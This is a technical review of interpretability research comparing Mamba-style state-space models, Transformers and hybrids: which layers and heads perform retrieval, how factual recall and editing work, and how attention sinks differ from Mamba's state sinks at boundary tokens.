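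*Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov et al., 2024) describes a pure Mamba model trained from scratch on 5.8 trillion tokens. The model's critical layers are slightly past the middle of the network, at about the same relative depth as Llama's. This is good evidence that an SSM can develop gather-and-aggregate on its own. However, the evidence comes from one model and one question format, which favours gathering at the end of each option. Repeating the masking test on other SSMs trained from scratch would make the case for convergence much stronger.

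### Small models and large ones

Bick and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Arora and colleagues to that group's use of shallow models and synthetic tasks. They still consider such models useful for learning what an architecture can express.

Now that Arora and colleagues have found induction inside Mamba's layers, much of the remaining difference between large pretrained models and small models trained on synthetic tasks may come from the tasks. When a key and value are adjacent, Mamba's short convolution can combine them. An answer option can be much longer than the four tokens the convolution covers, so the model has to gather it with its recurrence and leave the lookup to a later layer. If so, depth and real text matter less than the distance between the tokens the model has to combine. A synthetic task with long values would test this.

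### Which layers retrieve in hybrid models

Hybrid models show which kind of layer performs retrieval when a network can use either. Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues chose nine attention heads in layers 47 and 59 and zeroed the last row of each head's attention matrix. The heads could still move information between earlier positions, but not to the last position, where the model answers. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while the average score on knowledge tasks stayed at about 70. The intact Mamba layers did not make up for the loss.

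They also did the reverse, adding attention to an SSM. They trained a Mamba-2 copy of each Llama layer separately and assembled the copies without training them together. The assembled model scored 64 per cent on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 per cent on MMLU, against Llama's 67. Restoring Llama's layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50 per cent. The layer's aggregate head alone accounted for the rise to 44 per cent, and a second head in the same layer accounted for the rest. Restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered the score.

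One layer closes half the gap. The experiment is weaker evidence that SSM layers can't aggregate, because the copies were not trained together and so could not adapt to each other. The finished Llamba-8B, whose layers were trained together, reaches about 61 per cent without attention.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, make the strongest claim about this division of labour, that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked RecurrentGemma and Jamba, two families of hybrids, to find it. With all attention heads switched off, accuracy was zero, and repeating the text and the question didn't help. Keeping about 15 per cent of the heads was enough for nearly perfect retrieval. In Jamba, keeping only these heads lowered the MMLU score by about 6 points, compared with about 42 when all attention was removed.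 However, removing every attention head also disturbs the input to all later recurrent layers, so those layers might fail to retrieve the sentence for that reason alone.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B two contexts, each with its own small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a certain language. They then combined the KV cache from the first context with the recurrent state from the second. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the answer took its value from the first context and its language from the second. With only the recurrent state, the models never retrieved a value correctly. After reading a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", they also tended to report that "sleep" had been on it. The state seems to preserve the general meaning of the words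 better than the words themselves.

*Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a related result in Qwen3.5. Removing attention hurt performance more on questions that require retrieval, while removing the recurrent layers hurt ordinary language modelling more.

But recurrent layers can play a part in retrieval. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, gave models questions that take two lookups. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, where is the ball? The model first has to find "Alice", then use that name as the key to find "garden". The researchers copied the residual stream at the end of one such prompt into a second prompt, where Alice was somewhere else. If the model then gave Alice's location from the second prompt, the copied stream had carried the key, "Alice", rather than the answer, "garden".

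In Nemotron-H, a hybrid with 4 attention layers among its 28 token-mixing layers, the recurrent layers carried the key forward. The attention layers accounted for about 95 per cent of turning it into an answer, and eight heads in the last attention layer reproduced nearly the whole effect. Kale and colleagues then swapped Alice's and Bob's places in the memory of the recurrent layers after that point, changing nothing else. This raised the odds of Alice's new place against her old one by a factor of 2.7. Four of the seven hybrids they tested showed some such effect.

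This contradicts the claim that attention does all the retrieving, but the recurrent state's contribution is small. In normal operation the swap changed the odds without changing the model's first choice, and in Nemotron-H the effect disappeared when the answers were room numbers instead of places. Afendulev and colleagues found zero accuracy with the recurrent state alone, which is compatible with small shifts in the odds. The models also differ, so recurrent layers may retrieve in some hybrids but not in others.

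### How the division of labour arises in training

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained small hybrids that alternate full attention with a more efficient layer, such as Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet or attention over a short window. Limiting the efficient layers to about the last 2,048 tokens hardly affected predictions on long documents, but the same limit on full attention made them much worse. A probe for a fact hidden far back in the text improved almost only at the full-attention layers in the middle of the network. The choice of efficient layer mainly affected how fast the retrieval heads formed. Attention windows of 2,048 tokens delayed them, probably because the model could already predict most words from the text within the window.

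Bick and colleagues describe aggregation in hybrid models as naturally shifting to the attention layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* that this is not guaranteed. They trained models of 3.6 million parameters, with two attention layers and two layers of Kimi Delta Attention (a recurrent layer, despite its name), to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 tokens. The recurrent layers learned retrieval first, and the attention layers then learned much less of the task. Once the model makes few retrieval errors, little training signal remains for the other layers.

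When Shen and colleagues froze the recurrent layers partway through training, the attention layers' contribution to retrieval rose sharply. Attention also took over retrieval without freezing if long gaps were common enough in the training data. In language models with up to 1 billion parameters, freezing the recurrent layers early in training improved both retrieval and general language modelling. Which layers handle retrieval in a trained hybrid therefore depends partly on which layers learn first, as well as on what each kind of layer does best.

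### Keeping only the retrieval heads

If a few heads do most of the retrieving, a hybrid should need very few attention heads. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-1B in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They switched off each of the model's 512 heads in turn, measured the loss on the key-value test, and kept only the heads that mattered most. They replaced the rest with Mamba-2 heads, which they trained to imitate the original model.

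| Attention heads kept | Share of Llama's average on retrieval-heavy tests | Key-value test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 95.8% | 99.3% |

Scores on the knowledge tests were about the same with or without these heads. Hybrids that instead kept full attention in four evenly spaced layers, or 128 heads, reached between 89.3 and 98.3 per cent on the retrieval-heavy tests, depending on which layers they kept. A hybrid therefore needs far fewer attention heads if they are chosen well. The top 20 heads were spread over 11 of the model's 16 layers, so the two neighbouring layers found in pruned Llama-8B are not the whole retrieval system.

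MMLU improved less than the other retrieval-heavy tests. The score rose from 39.2 per cent with no attention heads to 42.1 with ten, while the original model scored 46.0. In a model of this size, the ability to find the letter of the right answer seems to explain only part of the gap.

With 20 attention heads in place, shrinking the SSM state from 64 to 8 lowered the retrieval-heavy average from 95.8 to 90.0 per cent of Llama's, and shrinking it to 4 lowered the average to 81.0 per cent. A pure SSM with the full state reached only 49.2 per cent. Much of a large state's capacity therefore seems to compensate for missing attention, though the losses from shrinking it suggest that the SSM heads still help with retrieval.

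Removing heads one at a time confirmed this. Eleven of the 20 attention heads were critical for the key-value test, compared with 5 of the 492 SSM heads. But the attention heads came pretrained from Llama. Given Shen and colleagues' findings, training may have put little pressure on the SSM heads to learn a task that other heads could already do.

Other groups use similar methods to decide where a converted model should keep its attention. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) keeps the layers that matter most for recall, and *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) includes a key-value test among the selection methods it compares. *HydraHead* (2026) selects individual heads and reports a gain of more than 10 per cent over hybrids that mix whole layers on hard reasoning benchmarks. Bick, Xing and Gu report results only for models below 3 billion parameters.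 Their test requires a single lookup, so it may miss heads that a model needs for questions that require two lookups, such as finding Alice's ball.

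## Factual recall and the transfer of interpretability methods

In the retrieval tests so far, the answer was in the prompt. A language model also has to recall facts from its weights, for example to complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in". Researchers had traced this kind of recall in Transformers before Mamba appeared, so it was a good test of whether interpretability methods developed for Transformers work on an SSM and reveal the same mechanisms.

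### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared a Mamba-1 model with a Pythia Transformer, each with 2.8 billion parameters. They began with patching. One prompt reads "Michael Jordan professionally played", and a second names Pelé instead, which changes the answer from basketball to soccer. They patched activations from the Jordan prompt into the Pelé prompt and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" came back:

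$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

This indirect effect is 0 if the activation makes no difference and 1 if it fully restores the original probability.

Across 400 facts, patching Mamba's residual stream had large effects at the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. The effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, since the model computes its answer from that position. The effect at the end of the subject suggests that Mamba has already retrieved something about the person by then. Earlier studies had found the same two sites in GPT models.

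The switch between the sites is abrupt. The subject's last token matters up to about layer 46 of 64. After that it hardly matters, and patching the prompt's last token restores the answer almost completely. Sen Sharma and colleagues found this division sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

The components of the two architectures correspond less closely. In Transformers, MLP outputs matter at the early site and attention outputs at the late one. This fits an account in which MLPs add facts about the subject and attention later retrieves the relevant one. Mamba's SSM output resembles attention in having strong effects only at the late site. However, no part of a Mamba layer acts only at the early site, as an MLP does. The output gate comes closest, but its effects are weak.

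Recall therefore happens at similar positions and depths in the two architectures, but the components that perform it are less similar. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the similarity in position and depth comes from the task. A model that processes text from left to right can first identify the subject at the subject's last token. If they are right, any such model would tend to recall facts there, and the shared location is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

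### Editing a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a fact by altering a single weight matrix $W$, which it treats as a memory that returns the value $Wk$ for a key $k$. Suppose the aim is to make a model name England, not France, as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron. ROME records the vector $k_*$ that enters $W$ at the last token of Macron's name. It then uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that leads the model to predict "England". The simplest change to $W$ that links the two is

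$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} k_*}$$

since $(W + \Delta)k_* = v_*$. Any key perpendicular to $k_*$ keeps its old output. The full method refines this formula to protect keys that are common in ordinary text. The change has rank one because $\Delta$ can only produce multiples of one vector.

In a Transformer, $W$ is the second matrix of an MLP. Mamba-1 has no MLPs, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tried three other matrices in every layer: the projection that leads to the convolution and SSM, the one that leads to the output gate, and the output projection. They made 2,000 edits and scored them on whether the new answer became more probable than the old one, whether the edit still worked when the prompt was reworded, and whether answers about similar subjects stayed the same.

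Edits to each of the three matrices succeeded in a range of early and middle layers, and editing the output projection worked best overall. Early-layer edits to the SSM's input often failed when the prompt was reworded, and edits to the gate's projection failed abruptly at some middle layers. For the gate and output projections, scores dropped after about layer 43, close to where patching the subject's last token stops having an effect.

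ROME therefore works on Mamba, but this doesn't show that the edited matrix had stored the original fact. Gradient descent optimizes the matrix's output to produce the new answer, and this may work at many places that feed into later layers. Earlier work on Transformers found that the layers identified by patching are not necessarily the best ones to edit. The first criterion is also lenient, because "England" only has to be more probable than "France", even if it isn't the model's top prediction.

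They also tested how later layers turn a subject's representation $s$ into an answer. For each relation, such as a company's headquarters, they averaged the model's derivatives over five examples to get a linear approximation, $\beta J s + b$. This approximation gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models, it failed on relations with many possible answers.

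### Following information between tokens

Attention knockout tests whether information passes directly from one token to another. In a Transformer, researchers set the attention weight between the two tokens to zero in several layers and check whether the answer becomes less probable. The obvious equivalent in Mamba is to remove one entry of the hidden attention matrix $M$. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried this and found that Mamba could often still use information from the blocked token, because the short convolution spreads that information over the next three positions and this is hard to undo exactly.

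Replacing a token's input to Mamba's convolution with an average value hides the token from all later positions. Hiding the subject in the earliest layers, where Mamba has to combine the tokens of a name, reduced the answer's probability, as did hiding it around layers 43 to 48. Hiding the other tokens, which specify the relation, cut the probability by up to half when done in the early-middle layers.

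Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to the finer method of setting single entries of $M$ to zero. They used 672 facts that Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2 all completed correctly, and cut links to the prompt's last token in nine neighbouring layers at a time. Cutting the link from the subject reduced the probability of the right answer in every model, most strongly when the layers were somewhat past the middle of the network.

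The other links differed between models. GPT-2 depended on the relation tokens in its earliest layers, and the SSMs in later ones. GPT-2 also relied heavily on the first token of the prompt, unlike the SSMs. In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, the last token's link to itself mattered too. Cutting it in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues don't explain this. The intervention may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, in which case the result is weak evidence of what the link usually does.

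The two studies blocked different connections between tokens, which may explain why they seem to disagree about when Mamba uses the relation tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues hid these tokens from each other as well as from the last token. Both results could hold if Mamba combines the words of the relation early and passes the result to the last token late.

Another possible explanation for the late effect is the off-by-one motif. In "Beats Music is owned by", the relation starts with "is", the token right after the subject. If Mamba writes information about "Music" into its state at the position of "is", cutting the relation tokens also removes information about the subject. Part of the difference from GPT-2 would then come from how the researchers grouped the tokens. Cutting the first token after the subject separately from the rest of the relation would test this.

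Endy and colleagues also sorted Mamba's channels by how quickly their state decays. Cutting the subject's link in only the slowest third had almost the same effect as cutting it in all channels, while cutting it in the fastest third had very little effect. Much of this follows from the equations, since a channel whose state decays within a few tokens can't carry information about the subject to the end of a prompt. The result is still useful for deciding which channels to examine first.

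### Steering, lenses and hidden knowledge

Knockouts must be adapted for Mamba because they act on the part of the layer that differs most from a Transformer. Methods that use only the residual stream transfer more easily. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three such methods on Mamba and RWKV and found that they largely worked without changes.

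The first, contrastive activation addition, steers a model towards a behaviour such as sycophancy. The researchers average the model's activations for answers that show the behaviour, subtract the average for answers that don't, and add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. They compared chat-trained versions of Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B, a Transformer pretrained on the same text collection. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in BTLM, and hardly affected sycophancy in either. RWKV with 7 billion parameters responded less strongly but more consistently than Llama 2 of the same size.

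A recurrent model can also be steered through its state. Paulo and colleagues subtracted RWKV's state after "Write in English" from its state after "Use French", and added half the difference once, just before the model's reply. RWKV told its story in French. In Mamba and RWKV, steering both the state and the residual stream worked only slightly better than steering just one, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already affects the state. The French result fits a later study by Afendulev and colleagues, in which hybrid models' answers took their language from the recurrent state.

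The second method, the tuned lens, extracts a provisional prediction from every layer. For each layer, researchers train a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ so that decoding $Ah + b$, where $h$ is the residual stream, approximates the model's final prediction. In Mamba, RWKV and Pythia, these predictions improved steadily with depth. Mamba's earliest layers mostly decoded to the current input token because these Mamba models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score the next token, while the other models use two separate matrices. This effect is unrelated to recurrence.

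The third test concerned knowledge that a model has but does not express. On 11 tasks, Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They then trained linear probes on easy Alice prompts and tested whether the probes could identify the correct answer in hard Bob prompts. A logistic-regression probe averaged 0.76 for Mamba and 0.69 for BTLM (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a difference-in-means probe averaged 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for BTLM. The main results list one BTLM probe at 0.52, but its scores on the individual tasks average 0.71. For both models, the probes scored nearly perfectly on sentiment and close to chance on modular addition.

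These results concern what the models represent, and Paulo and colleagues left circuit analysis to later work.

Later work by Jiang and Zhang shows that methods aimed at Mamba's own components need more care. They used the delta gate to identify important heads in Mamba-2. Changing the input-dependent part of the gate raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats (a unit of prediction error), while suppressing the outputs of the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The gate helped to find heads that matter, but most of those heads' effect did not come through the gate's input-dependent part.

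The steering gains that Mohan and colleagues report for SSMs are also less reliable than the average gain suggests. They report that Mamba improved most on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, by 17.5 per cent. But in their comparison of layers, steering the chosen subspaces left Mamba's IFEval accuracy unchanged at 72.5 per cent.

### Evidence that Mamba stores facts differently

Mohan and colleagues also report the strongest evidence that Mamba and Transformers recall facts differently. They removed what they call delta-sensitive subspaces, the activation dimensions that vary most across inputs, and measured perplexity on factual prompts with a missing answer. They compared Mamba-130M with GPT-2 Small, a Transformer with 124 million parameters. The table shows four of the nine relations they tested.

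| Relation | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after | Mamba before | Mamba after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 121.26 | 79.05 | 40.21 | 231.09 |
| Original network | 77.06 | 74.41 | 44.60 | 220.37 |
| Continent | 66.07 | 36.49 | 35.22 | 51.46 |
| Country of origin | 138.64 | 168.64 | 125.77 | 286.78 |

Mamba's perplexity rose on all nine relations, while GPT-2's fell on seven. Mohan and colleagues infer that Mamba keeps its factual knowledge in relatively few, overlapping subspaces. They give the rise as 394.1 per cent, but that figure is for only one relation, the original network of a television programme. The average rise over all nine is about 198 per cent, which is still very different from GPT-2's result.

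However, the GPT-2 model was trained on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, while Mamba-130M was trained on the much larger Pile. GPT-2 had higher perplexity on every relation even before the ablation, so it probably had less factual knowledge to lose.

The ablation is also weak evidence that knowledge sits in a few dimensions, since it selects 668 of 768, and removing that many could damage almost any ability. The reported overlap between facts has the same problem. In Mamba's first layer, the sets of dimensions for two different facts share about 745 of 768 on average, but sets this large must overlap almost completely.

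Mamba may also be more fragile. Mohan and colleagues found that small changes to its activations affected its output much more, with an average sensitivity of 75.7, compared with 17.6 for GPT-2. A disturbance of the same size would then raise Mamba's perplexity more, regardless of where it stores facts. A fairer test would train both models on the same text, remove the same share of dimensions from each, and repeat the removal with randomly chosen dimensions.

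Within Mamba's layer 20, removing the delta-sensitive subspaces raised accuracy on ordinary text from 63.5 to 78.0 per cent, while removing random subspaces as a control lowered it to 50.0 per cent. It is hard to see why removing the delta-sensitive subspaces should improve predictions in general but ruin them for facts. The two experiments may have removed different things, but until someone explains the conflict, the perplexity result is weak evidence about where Mamba stores knowledge.

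In their appendix, they report an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and Transformer circuits but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and conclude more broadly that features which look alike often encode different information. If this were right, studies that match features by when they fire would greatly overstate how similar the models are. But the paper defines neither score, so readers cannot check what 0.23 measures. The SAE is also unusually small, with 230 features for 768 dimensions, whereas Wang and colleagues used 24,576 features. It therefore compresses the activations, so each feature probably mixes several properties of the text.

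The scores also lack a baseline. A functional similarity of 0.23 would suggest a difference between architectures only if two Transformers scored much higher.

### How much circuits differ between Transformers

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied how circuits vary among Transformers. Six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", each with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The researchers then swapped the two numbers and used patching to find the components that determined the answer.

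In Qwen2.5-3B, two attention heads in layer 24 write the result of the comparison into the residual stream. A head in layer 20 feeds both, and later neurons turn the result into "Yes" or "No". Adding a multiple of the main direction in either head's output shifted the model's preference between the two answers roughly in proportion to the multiple, and often reversed it. The other three Qwen models have a similar arrangement at other depths, though two of them rely on one main head instead of two.

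Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B solve the task differently from the Qwen models, with information about the answer appearing much earlier and spread over many components. How the models tokenize numbers doesn't fully explain this difference, because the positions that matter suggest that Gemma, like Qwen, reads numbers digit by digit. Training data and methods could explain it, since the Qwen models come from one developer and the Llama and Gemma models were instruction-tuned.

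Bhardia and colleagues inferred that the comparison first appears in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B partly because the two main directions of variation in that layer's input did not separate "Yes" from "No" prompts. This is weak evidence, since the information could lie in a direction with less variation. Their main result is still a useful warning, because if two accurate Transformers can use different circuits for the same simple task, finding a different circuit in Mamba does not show that recurrence is the cause.

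Even training the same kind of model twice may give different circuits. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a study in which models with different random starting weights learned qualitatively different circuits for modular addition. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* disputes that interpretation, arguing that such networks converge on the same algorithm and geometry. Part of the difficulty is that researchers have no settled criterion for when two models have the same circuit, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*.

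Endy and colleagues provide such a baseline for factual recall by repeating their knockouts on three versions of Llama 3 and two of Mistral. In all five Transformers, information flowed from the subject to the last token at a similar depth, and the last token's link to itself mattered little. That link matters in Mamba-1 but not in Mamba-2, so it does not distinguish SSMs from Transformers in general. Reliance on the first token distinguishes the two more clearly, since nearly all the Transformers showed it and none of the SSMs did.

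## Boundary tokens and the sinks they form

Transformers rely on the first token even though it often has little to do with the answer. The usual explanation is softmax, but Mamba has no softmax and also responds unusually to the start of a text and to line breaks. These boundary tokens are therefore a good test of whether a pattern shared by both architectures has the same cause in each.

### Attention that has to go somewhere

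Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found the pattern while trying to run Transformers on very long texts. When they saved memory by keeping only the keys and values of the latest 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a book rose to 5,158. Perplexity was 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, and 5.60 when they replaced those first four with line breaks. The effect therefore depended on the tokens' position, not their meaning. They called these initial tokens attention sinks.

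They attribute sinks to the requirement that softmax weights sum to one, even when no token is relevant to a head. Suppose a head attends over 1,000 irrelevant tokens with equal scores. Each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of their values to the residual stream. If the first token's scaled score is instead 10 higher than the others, it takes about 96 per cent of the weight. If its value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

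Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much smaller than those of other tokens. They count a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By this measure, 99 per cent of Llama-3-8B's heads have a sink on ordinary text and 91 per cent on random tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter Transformer that puts 46.7 per cent of its attention on the first token.

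To test the explanation, Gu and colleagues trained small models with a sigmoid in place of the exponential in softmax. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one, 30 per cent of heads had a sink. Without the rescaling, 0.4 per cent did, and the models predicted text slightly better. In models with 1 billion parameters, replacing softmax with the sigmoid without rescaling reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45 to 2.5 per cent.

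Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require a sink. In one, a layer must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a softmax layer put substantial weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, it would have to shrink those tokens' values to nearly zero, and then it couldn't output their average at the trigger. It must therefore put nearly all the weight on the start-of-text token whenever the current token isn't a trigger. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to a fixed total, can solve the task without giving the start-of-text token any weight.

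A Mamba layer's weights can all be small at once too, so this argument gives Mamba no reason to form a sink.

### The state sink

Jiang and Zhang found that Mamba's delta gate opens unusually wide at the start-of-text token and at line breaks, a pattern they call the state sink. This could be useful because developers often train language models on documents joined end to end, and a model that clears its state at a boundary would carry less of one document into the next. It is not known whether this is why the gate opens there.

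To find the units responsible, they measured the gate's raw value $a$, before the function that makes it positive, on 30 documents from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A unit is a channel in Mamba-1 and a head in Mamba-2. For each unit $u$ and each class of token $c$ (start of text, line break, punctuation, or a word preceded by a space), they computed

$$d_{u,c} = \bar a_{u,c} - \bar a_{u,\text{other}}$$

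where the bars denote averages and "other" stands for a reference set of tokens outside the class. A unit responds to a class if $d_{u,c}$ exceeds 0.5. Units that respond only to the start of a text are start specialists, and units that respond to exactly two classes are dual. In four Mamba-1 models, from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the share of start specialists rose from 19 to 29 per cent. In three Mamba-2 models it stayed between 5 and 8 per cent.

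They then ablated all the start specialists in four of these models by silencing their outputs. They measured how much this raised the loss on the first eight tokens after the start of a text, and subtracted the increase caused by ablating the same number of randomly chosen other units. They did the same with Pythia's attention heads, counting a head as a specialist if it gave the start-of-text token more than 0.10 of its attention weight on average.

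| Model | Unit | Extra loss on WikiText-2 (nats) | Extra loss on the Pile (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | channel | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | channel | 2.13 | 1.64 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | head | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | head | 1.84 | 2.26 |
| Pythia-160M | head | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-1.4B | head | 2.22 | 1.92 |
| Pythia-2.8B | head | 1.58 | 1.66 |

An extra loss of 3.76 nats divides the typical probability of the right token by about 43. So in all three kinds of model, the units that respond to the start of a text matter for predicting what follows it. The effect sizes are harder to compare because specialists make up very different shares of each model. In some of Pythia's layers, up to 97 per cent of heads are specialists, which leaves too few other heads for an equally large control set.

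### A sink by one measure and not by another

Which of Mamba's units belong to the state sink depends on the measure used. Jiang and Zhang compared their start specialists with the top 10 per cent of units on each of four other measures: unusually large inputs to the SSM, how long information survives in the state, how often the gate's raw value is very high, and the decay rate stored in the weights. Before running the comparison, they predicted that at least three of the four sets would overlap with the specialists with a Jaccard index above 0.4. The observed values were between 0.07 and 0.15 (at 0.15, two sets of 100 units share about 26), and chance would give about 0.05.

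*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* applies the threshold of 0.3 to the hidden attention matrix of Falcon-Mamba-7B and finds that the first token's share of the weight grows with depth and dominates in the last layers. The paper also offers a theory that does not need softmax. In a simplified model, each layer pulls every token's vector towards the vectors of earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, so its direction stays fixed while it pulls on all the others, and almost all of them end up pointing in its direction or the opposite one. The proof assumes that all channels share one gate and one decay rate, and it omits the short convolution and the output gate. It also concerns where the vectors end up, not how much weight a layer puts on the first token.

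Yet Falcon-Mamba was among the SSMs that did not rely on the first token in the knockout experiments by Endy and colleagues. Ran-Milo cites those experiments as evidence that Mamba-based models have no sinks. Both findings can be right, since a large entry in the hidden attention matrix doesn't show that the answer depends on it. The knockout is also a milder intervention in Mamba than in a Transformer. Deleting an entry of Mamba's matrix leaves the others unchanged, whereas removing a token before the softmax shifts its weight to the remaining tokens. That shift ruined Llama's predictions when its first tokens left the cache.

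A large weight on early tokens may also reflect ordinary memory. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found that two Mamba models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, recalled the beginning and end of a sequence better than its middle. A small set of channels kept early tokens in the state, and ablations linked these channels to the models' better recall of the beginning. These channels preserve information from the early tokens, whereas a Transformer's sink token contributes almost nothing to a head's output.

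### Sinks in hybrid models

Hybrid models provide the clearest evidence that the Transformer's sink comes from softmax attention. In Transformers, the sink token usually has a few very large entries in its residual stream, called massive activations, which persist through most of the layers. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, tracked these entries in hybrids with one full-attention layer in every twelve. The entries peaked in the layer just before full attention at least 99.4 per cent of the time for all five recurrent designs used in the other layers. When they trained models with the attention layer at a different depth, the peak moved with it. Public hybrids built on Mamba-2, including Nemotron-H and Zamba2, showed the same pattern.

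In one hybrid, layer 11, a recurrent layer, wrote a large value into a single entry at the sink token. The attention heads in layer 12 then put much of their weight on that token, and layer 12 wrote an opposite value that largely cancelled the first. Recurrent layers can thus set up a sink for the next attention layer, but the large values mostly disappear between attention layers that are far apart.

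The models depend on these entries. Across six hybrids that use Gated DeltaNet, deleting the four largest entries at the first token before each attention layer lowered average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.6 to 29.4 per cent. Deleting four random entries made little difference in the two models where Su and colleagues tried it.

Attention sinks and state sinks are therefore alike mainly in which tokens they involve. Gu and colleagues note that Transformers can also form sinks at line breaks and full stops, so the overlap goes beyond the first token. But a softmax head uses its sink as a way to do nothing, and a Mamba layer doesn't need a sink for that. Both kinds of sink could form at boundaries because of the text itself, since detecting where documents start and lines end helps any model predict them. Models can also store information at line breaks, as the gather heads in Llama and Falcon-Mamba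 show, so a strong response to a line break isn't necessarily a sink.

### Finding a circuit or finding the circuit

In Mamba-2, ablating a second set of heads does at least as much damage as ablating the start specialists. Jiang and Zhang chose the heads with the highest gate activations for this second set. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the two sets have 254 heads each and share only 13.

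They then ablated the shared heads and the rest of each set separately. The table gives the extra loss, in nats, for tokens after the start of a text and for predicting line breaks. (The random control sets differ from those used earlier, so the specialists' figures do too.)

| Heads ablated | 1.3B, after start | 1.3B, line breaks | 2.7B, after start | 2.7B, line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
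| All high-activation heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Shared heads only | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists without shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| High-activation heads without shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The shared heads have a large effect for their number. In the smaller model, the specialists without the 11 shared heads do less damage than random heads. In the larger model, the same is roughly true of the high-activation heads for tokens after the start of a text. But in every column, at least one set still does clear damage without the shared heads, so they cannot account for the whole effect.

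Heads that respond similarly also don't necessarily have similar effects. The dual heads, up to 35 per cent of the total, respond to the start of a text much as they do to line breaks. The cosine similarity between the two patterns of gate activation is about 0.9, though random heads from similar depths reach 0.82 to 0.86. On WikiText-2, ablating the larger model's specialists raised the loss on line breaks by 7.42 nats more than ablating random heads did, while ablating its dual heads raised it by 5.79 nats less than ablating random heads did. On the Pile, both ablations raised the loss more than ablating random heads did, by 1.57 nats for the specialists and 0.53 for the dual heads, so the contrast depends heavily on the text.

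The gate's response also explains little of what the specialists do, since changing the input to their delta gates affects the loss far less than silencing their outputs. In Mamba-1, setting the specialists' step size to zero raised the loss after the start of a text by 1.7 to 3.0 nats, but this is a harsher intervention than the one in Mamba-2, which changed the gates' input but left a learned constant in place. When Jiang and Zhang instead set the gate in Mamba-1 to its median value, this loss rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 nats. The gap between the gate's response and the specialists' effect on the loss may therefore not be limited to Mamba-2.

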